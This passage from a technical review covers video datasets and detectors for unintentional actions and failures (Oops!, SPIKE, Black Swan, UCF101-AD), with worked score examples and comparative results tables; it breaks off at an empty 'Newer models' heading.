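The third part of *OmniFall* consists of 12,000 computer-generated clips of falls and ordinary actions, so the people in them have no actual intentions. The video generator tended to make people smile as they fell, so the researchers had to ask for startled or panicked faces.

*Mistake Attribution* (2025) creates "mistakes" by using software to pair existing videos with instructions that don't match them. For example, the instruction "pick up the sieve" might be paired with a video of someone picking up a pan. The label "mistake" refers to this mismatch. The person in the video meant to pick up the pan, did so successfully, and never saw the instruction. Such pairs could help train a program to check whether someone is following instructions, but they contain no evidence of how people behave when they get something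 wrong.

### One prank under every label

Suppose a man offers a friend a chair and pulls it away as she sits down. She lands on the floor and he laughs.

An *Oops!* worker would probably mark the moment the woman starts to drop. That mark is right for her, but the man's plan is succeeding, and one mark per clip can't record both. The problem also arises outside pranks. Epstein and colleagues' examples include two children playing a game that one of them has to lose. Parmar and Morris's rule for internet videos would exclude the clip because somebody else caused the fall. A *FunQA* annotator would mark the part that made them laugh, which might begin when the man reaches for the chair. *Black Swan* would treat the whole middle of the clip as an unexpected event, *UAL-Bench* would label it an unusual activity, and *OmniFall* would label the woman's descent a fall.

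Other clips separate the labels in other ways:

| Clip | Unintended? | Failed? | Surprising? | Anomalous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman trips and drops a cake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The chair prank | For her, not for him | For her, not for him | Yes | Yes |
| A footballer mishits a pass and it goes into the goal | Yes | Not by the score | Yes | Yes |
| An actor falls onto a mat | No | No | No | Not on a film set |
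| A beginner misses a skateboard trick for the fiftieth time | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A reward learner needs the first column for the person whose goal it is learning. Surprise is a poor substitute. If someone makes a trick shot after two hundred misses, the successful throw is probably the most surprising clip and also the best evidence of what the thrower wanted. A filter that removed surprising moments would discard that clip and keep the misses.

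Labels for failure are safer, but they count a mishit pass that goes into the goal as a success. This hardly matters for a robot that only has to get the ball into the goal, but a robot that is supposed to learn how to pass would be shown a bad pass labelled as a good one. *Oops!* comes closest to recording when real actions stop being intended, but it has no labelled successes to compare them with.

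| Collection | Size | What the label records | Clips without any failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oops!*, by Epstein and colleagues | 20,338 clips, 14,107 of them labelled (original count) | When onlookers think failure starts | Removed from the labelled sets |
| Win-Fail, by Parmar and Morris | 817 pairs | Whether the person completed the task | Yes, half |
| Something-Something, by Goyal and colleagues | Over 100,000 clips in the first release | The caption that the worker acted out | Yes |
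| *FunQA*, by Xie and colleagues | 4,365 clips | When a viewer felt amused or shocked | Yes, including successful magic tricks |
| *Black Swan* | 1,655 clips from *Oops!* | An unexpected event | No ordinary successes, but some pranks |
| *UAL-Bench*, by Abdullah and colleagues | 1,836 test clips | A departure from expected norms | Yes |
| *OmniFall*, by Schneider and colleagues | 818 real clips, 12,000 artificial clips and 14 hours of staged footage | What the body is doing in each frame | Yes, but not among the real clips |
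| *IntentQA* | 4,303 clips | What an action was for | Yes |

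## How does a trained classifier find the moment an action goes wrong?

Most detectors trained on *Oops!* score many short, overlapping clips from a video and place the onset of failure at the clip that looks most like the start of an accident. Epstein and colleagues set three tasks for these detectors. In classification, the detector labels a one-second clip as intentional, transitional or unintentional. In localization, it finds the onset in a whole video. In anticipation, it predicts the label of the clip that comes 1.5 seconds after the one it is given.

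### A window slides over the kitchen

For each of the 37 one-second windows in the kitchen clip, the classifier takes in 16 frames and returns a probability for each of the three labels. Here are some invented scores, with the trip at second 6 as before:

| Window (seconds) | Intentional | Transitional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0–4.0 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 5.0–6.0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
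| 5.5–6.5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 6.0–7.0 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 7.0–8.0 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

The transitional score peaks in the window from 6.0 to 7.0 seconds, so the predicted onset is the centre of that window, 6.5 seconds. The prediction is scored against the nearest of the three workers' marks given earlier (5.5, 6.0 and 6.8 seconds), which is 0.3 seconds away. It is therefore correct under the one-second tolerance but wrong under the quarter-second one. A prediction one step later, at 6.75 seconds, would have been correct under both, although it would have been further from the other two workers' marks.

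A program that takes the peak of the transitional score as the onset ignores how high the peak is, so it returns an onset even if the score never rises above 0.05 or nobody in the video has an accident.

Most answers in the anticipation task require no foresight. In the kitchen clip, 31 of the 37 windows have a partner 1.5 seconds later. In 15 of these pairs, the woman is walking normally in both windows. In another 10, the accident has already begun in the earlier window, so the later one must count as unintentional. In only 6 pairs is she walking normally in the earlier window but having the accident in the later one. A program that labelled every earlier window correctly and always predicted no change would get 25 of the 31 right, or 81 per cent.

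### Speed, context and order

Epstein and colleagues first trained their networks by self-supervised learning on unlabelled fail videos. They tried three training tasks, each based on a cue that might reveal an accident.

In the speed puzzle, the network has to predict whether a video was sampled at 4, 8, 16 or 30 frames per second, which determines how fast it appears to play. The network always receives 16 frames, so they span anything from four seconds down to about half a second. A single frame doesn't show the sampling rate, so the network has to learn about motion and about how long familiar events usually take. The paper also cites psychologists' finding that slow motion makes an action look more deliberate to people.

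The context puzzle rests on the idea that accidents depart from what one would expect. The network sees the clips on either side of a gap and guesses the features of the missing clip, meaning the list of 512 numbers with which the network summarises it. It then has to pick the missing clip out from a batch of others. If z measures how well the guess matches each candidate, the probability of the right choice is

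p = exp(z_true) / [exp(z_true) + Σ exp(z_other)].

If the match score is 2 for the right clip and 0 for each of three decoys, p is 7.4/10.4, or about 0.71, and training increases it. The puzzle is used only to learn useful features. Unlike a method that scores surprise directly, the detector does not use a bad guess as a sign that the action has gone wrong.

For the order puzzle, software shuffles three clips taken half a second apart, and the network chooses among the six possible orders. Intended action usually comes before unintended action in these videos, and a fall is hard to mistake for the same fall played backward.

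After the puzzle, the researchers trained a classifier on the labelled clips in two ways. In one, which took less computation, they froze the network and fitted only a linear classifier on top of its features. In the other, they fine-tuned the network, adjusting all of it along with the classifier. The difference matters when comparing scores, because fine-tuning alone can add ten points.

### The scores of 2019

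Epstein and colleagues built the best detector of 2019 without the puzzles. They took a network trained on Kinetics, a collection of more than 600,000 videos labelled with the action they show, and fine-tuned it on *Oops!*. The detector classified 64.0 per cent of clips correctly, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. It located the onset to within one second in 75.9 per cent of videos and to within a quarter of a second in 46.7 per cent.

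Speed was the most useful of the three cues. With frozen features, the speed network came close to the Kinetics network at classification (53.4 against 53.6) and at localization within a quarter of a second (36.6 against 37.8). Context and order did much worse. At localization within one second, context scored 52.0 and order 43.3, both below the 53.1 from always guessing the middle of the video. At anticipation, context scored 51.2 and order 51.0; the paper puts chance at 50.0.

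To measure human performance, the researchers had a fourth worker mark the test videos and scored the marks as they would a program's. This human consistency was 88.0 per cent within one second and 62.1 per cent within a quarter of a second. The figures measure agreement between people, so they aren't a strict upper limit on a program's score. A program that always landed in the middle of the workers' marks could beat a single worker who is sometimes early and sometimes late.

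### A better use of order

The poor result for order was puzzling because order is almost the only thing that all fail videos have in common. Zatsarynna and colleagues traced the failure to how the earlier paper set up the task. Clips half a second apart tend to look alike. A skater who is about to lose balance looks much like one who isn't, and the difference is visible only when the clip is compared with the rest of the video.

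They therefore used a simpler task, with clips drawn from anywhere in the video. The network receives two clips together, in random order, and predicts which came first. A second training objective, a contrastive loss, pulls the features of neighbouring clips together and pushes apart those of clips that are at least three steps apart in the same video or come from different videos. It does this because neighbours probably have the same label, while distant clips may well have different ones. The two losses have equal weight.

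With frozen features, this raised classification accuracy from 53.4 to 60.9 per cent, and the order loss alone accounts for most of the gain. Localization accuracy rose to 70.5 and 41.3 per cent at the two tolerances, both above the frozen Kinetics network. With a tenth of the labels, the method still scored 59.2 per cent in classification. After fine-tuning, though, it scored 61.9 per cent, barely above the old speed network's 61.6. So the new features mainly reduced the number of labels needed, since a network fine-tuned on all the labels could learn nearly as much without those features.

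Their anticipation results come with a warning. When Zatsarynna and colleagues reran the 2019 networks, they could not reproduce the published scores:

| Anticipation accuracy | Published in 2019 | Rerun in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics network | 59.7 | 67.6 |
| Speed network | 56.7 | 61.5 |

Their method scored 62.4, which is 5.7 points above the published speed result but only 0.9 above the rerun of it. The rerun Kinetics network still scored higher. They reported both sets of numbers, but anyone who uses the 2019 column as the baseline will overstate later progress.

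### Fake stumbles and the whole video

Duka, Kukleva and Schiele (2022), in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Training for Unintentional Action Recognition*, went back to motion. People who stumble often speed up to keep their balance, and people who fall or slide change direction. The researchers imitated such changes by tampering with the order of frames. Take ten frames of someone walking steadily, numbered 1 to 10:

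| Alteration | What the network sees |
|---|---|
| Speed-up | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 (or every fourth or eighth frame) |
| Speed-up from a random point | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Double flip | 1 to 10, then back to 1 |
| Shuffle | All ten in random order |
| Warp | A random selection, in the right order, such as 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 |

The network has to identify which alteration was made, if any. Of the five, the speed-up from a random point looks most like a stumble, because the walk starts out normal and then changes suddenly. Leaving it out of training also caused the largest drop in the final classification score, from 76.9 to 74.7.

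Their detector has two levels, both transformers, which are networks in which each item in a sequence can use information from the others. The lower level turns the 16 frames of a clip into one summary. The upper level revises each clip's summary using the surrounding clips, so footage of the woman on the floor can influence the label of the clip in which she sways. The alterations train both levels, first on the frames within a clip and then on the clips within a video.

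On top sits a conditional random field, which chooses the labels for all the clips together. It gives each possible sequence of labels L the score

s(L) = Σ [T(L_{t−1}, L_t) + E(t, L_t)],

where E(t, L_t) is the evidence that clip t has a certain label and T is how readily that label follows the one before. Suppose that the woman swerves round a cat on her way to the rug, and that the detector sees five clips, with these invented values of E:

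| Clip | Intentional (I) | Transitional (T) | Unintentional (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, walking | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, swerving | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3, walking | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, tripping | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5, on the floor | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Classified one at a time, the clips are labeled I, U, I, T, U, with the swerve as a brief accident. Now suppose the transition score adds 1 when I follows I or U follows U, adds nothing for a step from I to T or from T to U, and subtracts 2 for a jump between I and U in either direction. The sequence I, U, I, T, U has 9.5 points of evidence and loses 4, for a total of 5.5. The sequence I, I, I, T, U has 9 points of evidence and gains 2, so it has the higher total, 11, and the swerve is labeled intentional, as part of the walk.

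In the real detector, the network learns T during training by raising the correct sequence's score relative to all the others. To label a new video, it uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard shortcut that finds the best sequence without trying each one. The learned values in T strongly favour the order intentional, transitional, unintentional. That suits *Oops!*, where nearly every video has one accident and ends soon after it. Duka and colleagues expect the method to do notably worse on videos with more frequent changes. A video of a woman who trips, gets up and walks on with the cake would be one example.

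The full detector classified 76.9 per cent of clips correctly. The paper's ablations, in which the researchers remove parts of the system and measure accuracy again, show how much each part contributed. Features from the underlying image network alone gave 58.4 per cent, and the lower level raised this to 60.9. The upper level, which adds information from the rest of the video to each clip, brought the largest gain, to 69.6. Training on the alterations raised accuracy to 74.3, and the random field raised it to 76.9.

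The detector scored 78.1 on anticipation, which the paper presents as a 21.4-point gain over the old speed network. The gain over the rerun speed network would still be large, at 16.6 points. Oddly, the detector was better at labelling clips it hadn't seen than clips it had, and its score rose to 79.3 at two seconds ahead. Duka and colleagues explain that looking further ahead brings in a larger share of unintentional clips, which their detector labels best.

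### When the annotators disagree

All the methods so far treat the workers' marks as exact. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) argued in *Probabilistic Temporal-Label Aggregation for Unintentional Action Localization* that the marks are often matters of opinion. When a man jumps onto a bed and falls off, one annotator marks the start of the jump and another marks the moment he touches the bed. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Probabilistic Temporal Modeling for Unintentional Action Localization*, which describes a boy who falls into the water while throwing a fishing net. The three annotators marked the start of the throw, the turn of his body, and the fall, each of which is reasonable under a slightly different interpretation of when the action goes wrong.

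The remedy is to replace each mark with a bell-shaped curve centred on it, so that a near miss costs the network less than a wild one. The target for training is a weighted average of the three curves. The middle mark begins with half the weight and the outer two with a quarter each, and marks close to the network's current prediction then count for more. In the 2022 version the multiplier is

α = 2 − |ŷ − y|/ξ

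for a mark y less than ξ away from the prediction ŷ, and 1 for any mark further off. In the kitchen, with marks at 5.5, 6.0 and 6.8, a prediction of 6.5 and ξ set to one second for illustration, the multipliers are 1, 1.5 and 1.7. The weights move from 25, 50 and 25 per cent to about 18, 53 and 30.

This is meant to find the most reliable annotator, but it gives extra weight to whoever agrees with the network. If the network has learned to respond only at the splash, it will give more weight to an annotator who also marked the moment too late. Zhou and colleagues report that their detector still tends to react to large visual changes. In one video, it picked the moment a man came off a cow, although the trouble had started with the cow's behaviour.

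Still, the method helped a little. With exact marks, the network placed 69.8 per cent of onsets within one second and 38.0 per cent within a quarter of a second. With curves, these figures rose to 71.6 and 38.4, and with the shifting weights to 73.2 and 40.2. The later version also trains the same network to match the whole stretch of video after the onset and to predict the onset as a single number. The gains it reports imply scores of 76.1 and 47.2, again with frozen features.

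### Showing the detector what success looks like

A detector can also learn to guess when an accident happens from the type of activity. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unintentional Action Localization via Counterfactual Examples*, found that accidents in the training set's skateboarding videos mostly happen between 1.6 and 4.2 seconds into the video, and those in its handstand videos between 2.1 and 6.3 seconds. A network that recognises a skateboard can therefore guess when a fall will happen, whether or not it can see one. This guess is unreliable because the accidents in the test videos cluster at other times.

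To counter this, they collected videos in which nothing goes wrong. They searched YouTube for the activity described in each labelled training video, such as riding a unicycle, took the top result and had three people check it. This gave 3,004 videos, one for each training video whose activity the annotators could name.

For each accident, a program finds the point in the matching successful video that most resembles the part before the accident. It then attaches what happened next in the successful video to the beginning of the accident video. In the kitchen example, the result would be the woman's first six seconds followed by somebody else reaching a table with a cake. During training, the network receives the original and the spliced version, and the training objective rewards different outputs for the two. Both start with the same walk, so the network can't distinguish them by the activity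 and has to use what follows.

One weakness of the splice is that a network could tell the two versions apart by the jump when the woman turns into another person in another kitchen. Choosing the joining point carefully should make the jump less noticeable, and the method did worse when the researchers chose the point at random. Adding more successes also helped. Going from 1,000 spliced examples to 2,000 raised the fine-tuned classification score by 3.3 points, and going from 2,000 to 3,004 raised it by another 3.1.

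With fine-tuning, the method scored 82.6 per cent in classification. Its stated gains over the fine-tuned Kinetics network imply localization scores of about 81.2 per cent within one second and 55.4 per cent within a quarter of a second. These are the highest scores of the methods described here, and this is the only one of those methods that trains on ordinary successes. However, the test videos all contain accidents.

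*Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) tries to reduce labelling work by learning from labels for whole videos, without marked onsets. It finds a goal-directed stretch and an unintentional stretch in each video, and its training discourages the two from overlapping and keeps them in order. The score is the overlap between the predicted stretch and the true one, divided by the total time the two cover. If the true accident lasts from second 6 to second 10 and the method predicts 5 to 9, the overlap is 3 seconds out of 5, or 0.6. The method beat an earlier one by 12.8 per cent for goal-directed stretches and 13.5 per cent for unintentional ones, but these scores can't be compared with the share of onsets located within a second.

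In *Transferable Unintentional Action Localization With Language-Guided Intention Translation*, a later paper on supervised detectors, Xu, Rao and colleagues (2025) use language as a guide to intention. They say earlier work mostly treated the problem as a yes-or-no decision at each moment.

### Why the labels improved more than the timing

| Method | Network | Classification | Onset within 1 s | Onset within 0.25 s |
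|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fourth human worker | – | – | 88.0 | 62.1 |
| Speed, Epstein and colleagues | Frozen | 53.4 | 65.3 | 36.6 |
| Kinetics, Epstein and colleagues | Frozen | 53.6 | 69.2 | 37.8 |
| Kinetics, Epstein and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 64.0 | 75.9 | 46.7 |
| Trajectory model, Epstein and Vondrick | Frozen | 70.3* | 72.4 | 39.9 |
| Weighted curves, Zhou and colleagues | Frozen | – | 73.2 | 40.2 |
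| Contrast and pair order, Zatsarynna and colleagues | Frozen | 60.9 | 70.5 | 41.3 |
| Alterations and random field, Duka and colleagues | Frozen image network | 76.9 | 72.8 | 42.8 |
| Curves with three objectives, Xu and colleagues | Frozen | 79.2* | 76.1* | 47.2* |
| Spliced successes, Xu and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 82.6 | 81.2* | 55.4* |

All scores are percentages, and an asterisk marks a score calculated from the gains a later paper reports. Small differences between rows mean little, because the test sets vary even more than the counts given earlier suggest. The 2021 and 2022 papers by Zhou, Xu and their colleagues use only 3,593 videos. The two 2022 papers led by Xu also classify single frames, while the other papers classify one-second clips.

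Even so, classification has improved more than localization. From the fine-tuned Kinetics network of 2019 to the spliced-successes method, classification gained 18.6 points, while localization gained 5.3 within one second and 8.7 within a quarter of a second. In the most extreme case, the detector by Duka and colleagues beats the Kinetics network by nearly 13 points in classification but loses to it in localization at both tolerances.

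A program can classify most windows correctly and still fail to locate the onset. Suppose it gets the order of events right in the kitchen clip but puts the trip at 7.25 seconds, 1.25 seconds after the true onset at second 6. It labels 29 of the 37 windows correctly, or 78 per cent, which is slightly more than the best score of Duka and colleagues, but it fails both localization tests against that onset. Transitional clips are also rare, making up about a tenth of the clips in that paper's sample. A program could mislabel all of them and still score about 90 per cent in classification, yet localization depends entirely on the transitional score.

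The techniques that raised classification scores help more with telling whether a clip comes before or after an accident than with finding where the accident starts. In the example with the cat, the random field removed a false alarm two clips before the trip. It could not have helped choose between I, I, I, T, U and I, I, T, U, U, because T adds 2 to both and only the evidence from the clips can separate them. Seeing the whole video also helps classification more than localization. When Duka and colleagues added the upper level and the random field to their lower level, the classification score rose from 65.5 to 76.9, but localization rose only from 72.2 to 72.8 within one second and from 41.4 to 42.8 within a quarter of a second.

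Duka and colleagues suspect that the training data has too few transitional clips. This is probably only part of the explanation, because they already compensated by giving each transitional clip nearly five times the weight of an unintentional one. Their other suggestion, that overlapping clips blur the boundary, seems stronger. Neighbouring windows share 12 of their 16 frames, so the network has to pick out a peak among nearly identical clips. The people who marked the onsets also disagreed with each other, which blurs the boundary further.

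Timing improved when researchers worked on it directly. Simply fine-tuning the Kinetics network in 2019 raised accuracy at locating the onset to within a quarter of a second by 8.9 points, probably because the network could adapt how it processes motion. Training on curves around the onset, with the network frozen, raised it by 9.4 points.

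## Can video-language models recognise accidents without such training?

A video-language model takes video and text as input and answers in text. Its developers have already trained it on very large datasets, so a researcher can ask it about a fail video without first labelling any onsets, which is called zero-shot use. Ravi and colleagues tested the simplest version in September 2025. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, frames from each *Oops!* test video and told it to label every frame 1 if it was surprising and 0 if it wasn't. The model located the onset of failure to within a quarter of a second in 6.6 per cent of videos and to within one second in 9.6 per cent.

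The second figure is worse than guessing. In a clip of the median length, 7.6 seconds, a random guess should fall within one second of the onset about 26 per cent of the time. (The paper's figure for random guessing is 2.6 per cent, which must be a misprint, because it gives 6.8 per cent for the stricter test.) A score this far below chance suggests that the method is at fault as well as the model. With only two labels to choose from, many frames tie. If ties went to the first frame, for example, the prediction would nearly always be wrong, because *Oops!* excludes clips that go wrong at the very beginning.

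### Surprise as a shift between guesses

Ravi and colleagues then used the same model in a different way, with a method called SPIKE. It goes through the video in steps:

1. The model receives a written summary of the video so far and the last four frames.
2. It writes three guesses, of 8 to 10 words each, about what will happen next.
3. It scores each guess by how probable it finds those words, and SPIKE scales the three scores so that they add up to 1.
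4. The next frame arrives. The model answers yes or no to whether each guess is true of it, and SPIKE scales the three probabilities of "yes" in the same way.
5. SPIKE calculates how far the second set of numbers has moved from the first.

The measure in the last step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P(i) is the share of guess i before the new frame and Q(i) its share afterwards, the surprise is

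S = Σ Q(i) ln[Q(i)/P(i)].

Suppose that the new frame shows the woman in the kitchen pitching forward over the rug. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

| Guess | Before the frame, P | After the frame, Q | Q ln(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She carries the cake to the table | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| She puts the cake down on the counter | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| She stumbles and drops the cake | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.41 |

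The surprise is 2.13. If the frame had shown her taking another ordinary step, the shares might have moved only to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and the surprise would have been less than 0.01. SPIKE takes the frame with the highest surprise as the onset.

SPIKE depends heavily on its guesses. If the three guesses are that she carries the cake to the table, puts it on the counter or hands it to a child, the fall makes all of them false. Suppose their shares before the frame were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model then gives "yes" probabilities of only 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, so the surprise is zero. SPIKE can therefore miss an accident if none of its guesses comes closer to the truth than the others.

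SPIKE-RL tries to improve the guesses by reinforcement learning. Nobody has written down the right guesses for thousands of video segments, so the researchers reward the model for its caption of the whole video, which they can check. The model goes through each training video three times, making different guesses each time. On each pass, it writes a caption from frames selected using the surprise scores, with more frames taken from the surprising parts. A second language model grades the caption from 0 to 1 against one written by a person. If the three captions get 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, training makes the guesses behind the third more likely and those behind the first less likely.

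SPIKE-RL was trained on 2,000 videos, 30 per cent of them from the *Oops!* training set. It learns from fail videos and descriptions of them, but never from marked onsets. Only plain SPIKE works without any such training.

### Does SPIKE-RL match people?

| Method | Date | Onset within 0.25 s | Onset within 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labelling frames | September 2025 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| SPIKE | September 2025 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
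| SPIKE-RL | September 2025 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| Kinetics network, fine-tuned | 2019 | 46.7 | 75.9 |
| Spliced successes | 2022 | 55.4 | 81.2 |
| A fourth human worker | 2019 | 62.1 | 88.0 |

SPIKE-RL scores slightly higher than the human worker and well above every trained detector at the tight tolerance. At the loose tolerance of one second, it scores 19 points below the worker and also below a network from 2019. Ravi and colleagues report that SPIKE-RL is about as good as earlier methods at this tolerance, but they compare it with only two, which score 65.3 and 69.5.

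SPIKE-RL gains surprisingly little when the tolerance widens from a quarter of a second to one second. It gains 6.2 points, while the human worker gains 25.9. A wider tolerance helps a person who marks the trip half a second late. SPIKE-RL seems either to find the right moment almost exactly or to choose a different event, in which case a wider tolerance doesn't help. This explanation is plausible because, according to the paper's appendix on metrics, the prediction is the single frame with the highest surprise. In one video of people on Segways, SPIKE-RL's surprise peaks when a woman falls and has a smaller peak later on. If the later peak had been higher, the prediction would have missed the fall.

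The two scores are also calculated differently. In the original test, a mark is correct if it is near any of three other workers' marks, so in a clip with two accidents the fourth worker could be right by marking either. The appendix compares SPIKE-RL's prediction with a single transition time. This difference could explain some of the shortfall at one second, but it makes the score at a quarter of a second even more remarkable.

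That score is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which says SPIKE examines only 8 frames of any video up to a minute long. In the ten-second kitchen clip, the frames would be 1.25 seconds apart, so only 40 per cent of possible onsets would lie within a quarter of a second of one. In a clip of median length, the figure is 53 per cent. The mismatch is worse for the *Mr. Bean* scenes, which last from 12 to 60 seconds. Eight evenly spaced frames would put at most a third of the moments within a quarter of a second of a frame, yet SPIKE-RL scores 57.4 per cent on these scenes. The researchers probably used more frames for these tests than the appendix lists. Until somebody reruns the method with known settings, the claim that it matches people at the quarter-second tolerance is doubtful.

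A comparison with human ratings gives better evidence that SPIKE measures roughly what it is meant to. People watched 100 *Oops!* videos and rated the model's guesses before and after each new frame. Surprise scores calculated from their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with SPIKE's scores and 0.87 with SPIKE-RL's, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Expected failures and surprising successes

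Even a perfect measure of surprise would give some failures low scores and some successes high ones. When a man saws through the branch he is sitting on, a good model might give the fall a probability of 0.80 in advance, with 0.15 for more sawing and 0.05 for climbing down. If the probabilities after the branch breaks are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the surprise is only 0.09, although the man did not intend to fall. A successful trick shot can score much higher if the model predicted a miss. If the probability of "it goes in" rises from 0.05 to 0.95, while "it misses" drops from 0.90 to 0.03 and "he doesn't throw" from 0.05 to 0.02, the surprise is 2.68, which is higher than for the woman's fall with the cake.

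SPIKE might still find the man's fall, because it looks for the point of highest surprise within each clip, and the rest of the sawing may be even less surprising. But a builder who removed every clip above a single surprise threshold would keep the fall and remove the trick shot. This filter would get worse as the model got better at predicting accidents, because fewer accidents would exceed the threshold.

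SPIKE's guesses are more useful for this purpose than its score. They are in ordinary language, so a builder could ask which guess describes what the person wanted and whether the events favoured a different one. For the trick shot, the events would favour the guess that describes what the thrower wanted. Making this comparison would require the model to know the person's goal, which it can't get from surprise alone.

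### Explaining what went wrong

Researchers have also asked models to say why an action failed. Grover, Vineet and Rawat (2024), in *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities*, tested early video-language models on 3,500 *Oops!* videos, for which people had described the intention and what went wrong. GPT-3.5 scored each model's explanation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the human one. The best model, Video-ChatGPT, averaged 0.242, and three other video models scored below 0.07.

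The models often hallucinated, describing things that weren't in the video. Even when they recognised that something had gone wrong, they often gave a generic reason that wasn't based on what was visible. Asking Video-ChatGPT to reason step by step didn't help, and it scored 0.236.

Grover and colleagues noticed that when they asked the same question repeatedly, one answer in every few was right. Their method, Dream of Thoughts, therefore has the model write several descriptions of the video and then choose the best in a multiple-choice question. The model does the same for the person's goal, using the chosen description, and for the reason the attempt failed, using the chosen goal. For the kitchen clip, the three chosen answers might be "a woman carries a cake", "she wants to put it on the table" and "her foot catches the rug". This method raised the score to 0.279. When the model wrote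 only one description, the score fell to 0.180, probably because a false description caused errors in the later steps.

Telling the model the person's goal made a much larger difference, raising Video-ChatGPT's score from 0.242 to 0.621. But some of that improvement may have come from guessing. A model told that somebody is trying to ride a skateboard down a handrail could give a good answer, such as "they lost their balance", without seeing any video. Grover and colleagues found cases where the model gave the right reason from the goal alone, although its average score fell substantially without any frames. Neither increasing the number of frames from one to 100 nor taking more of them from after the onset made much difference.

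When someone is following a recipe or assembling furniture, the task often makes the goal clear. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) reports that zero-shot models approached or beat fully supervised methods at finding mistakes in such videos. In a fail video from the web, the model has to infer the goal, and in Grover and colleagues' 2024 results, early models scored poorly at inferring the goal and explaining the failure together.

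*Black Swan* tests explanation more systematically. In the Forecaster task, a model sees only the opening of a video and predicts what comes next. In the Detective task, it sees the opening and the ending and infers the hidden middle. In the Reporter task, it sees the whole video and describes what happened. The second and third tasks also test whether a model abandons an explanation that new footage rules out. For the kitchen clip, a model that has seen the woman walking and then the cake on the floor might reasonably infer that somebody bumped into her, but it should drop that idea once it sees the middle.

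When the benchmark appeared in December 2024, *Black Swan* reported gaps of up to 32 per cent between people and models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In September 2025, Ravi and colleagues published newer scores for the multiple-choice Reporter questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 67.2 per cent correctly with evenly spaced frames and 69.5 per cent when SPIKE-RL chose the frames. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 69.4 to 71.7 per cent. Scores were lower, between 49.6 and 58.6 per cent, when frames were chosen by how much the picture changed, because camera movements and cuts also change the picture.

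Targeting the surprising moment more accurately added only 2.3 points for either version. This fits what Grover and colleagues found when they took extra frames from around the onset. Showing these models more of the accident wasn't enough for them to interpret it correctly.

*The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026) invited new entries from February to 15 April 2026. The rules, on the page *BlackSwan Challenge*, limit the contest to multiple-choice questions, with 827 videos for validation and 828 for testing. The scores above all predate the contest. They date from 2024 and 2025, and other models have since overtaken the ones tested, so they do not show how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

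### Actions that never happen

All of these tests use videos in which something goes wrong. A model could do well on them and still accept that an action took place when it didn't. *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, June 2026) introduces a benchmark for this error, UCF101-AD, which contains 11,283 clips. AD stands for "action denial".

In some of the clips, a person performs a familiar action, such as dunking a basketball. In many more, the setting suggests the action but nobody performs it. In some of these, the person does nothing like the action, such as standing next to a piano without playing. In others, people do something else in the same place, such as dribbling and passing but never dunking. The model chooses among 11 descriptions, so random guessing would score about 9 per cent. For the clips without the action, the options include the action the setting suggests and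 "None".

The researchers tested 20 models. Most were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the action happened and only 20 to 35 per cent of the time when it didn't. Here are some of the scores, all from June 2026:

| Model | Action happens | Setting only suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 96.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.6 | 45.7 |
| Ovis2.5-9B, with reasoning | 96.7 | 40.4 |
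| Ovis2.5-9B | 97.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.4 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1 | 21.5 |
| Valley-Eagle-7B | 96.4 | 11.1 |

The largest Qwen model did much better than the smaller one. Reasoning before answering raised Ovis2.5-9B's score by 6 points, but the reasoning version of Kimi-VL scored 20.9 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent for the ordinary version. Models with strong language abilities improved substantially when the researchers gave them a written outline of how the people, objects and movements in a scene relate to the action, and asked them to check whether its conditions held. This suggests that part of the problem is that models fail to check these conditions.

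UCF101-AD contains no failed attempts, because its annotators rejected clips with even part of the target action. Failed attempts are probably harder for models, because they can show most of the movement as well as the setting, as when a basketball player runs at the hoop, jumps and loses the ball. A model that reports a dunk when nobody has jumped is probably even more likely to report one here. That would be wrong under the benchmark's definition, which counts an action only when it is complete, so that moving a golf club slightly, for example, is not a swing.

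Suppose a builder uses such a model to caption web videos. If a beginner misses a skateboard trick fifty times, the model could write fifty captions saying that they landed it. A reward learner trained on those captions would then learn from fifty falls labelled as successes. The worst case is when no attempt succeeds, because the collection then has no real successes to offset the mislabelled falls.

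The wrong caption would be an unreliable guide to the goal, even though it would name what the beginner was trying to do. The same model might report a dunk for players who are only dribbling, because its guess would come from the court and the ball, regardless of what the players were trying to do.

Pretended actions can cause a similar error. *Something-Something*, the collection of acted clips, includes people pretending to tear things. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (2026) tested a classifier on combinations of actions and objects, some of which weren't in its training data. The classifier mislabelled 99 per cent of the clips of people pretending to tear paper, most often as tearing the paper slightly or folding it. It isn't a general video-language model, but it made the same mistake of labelling a pretended action as a real one.

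### Newer models

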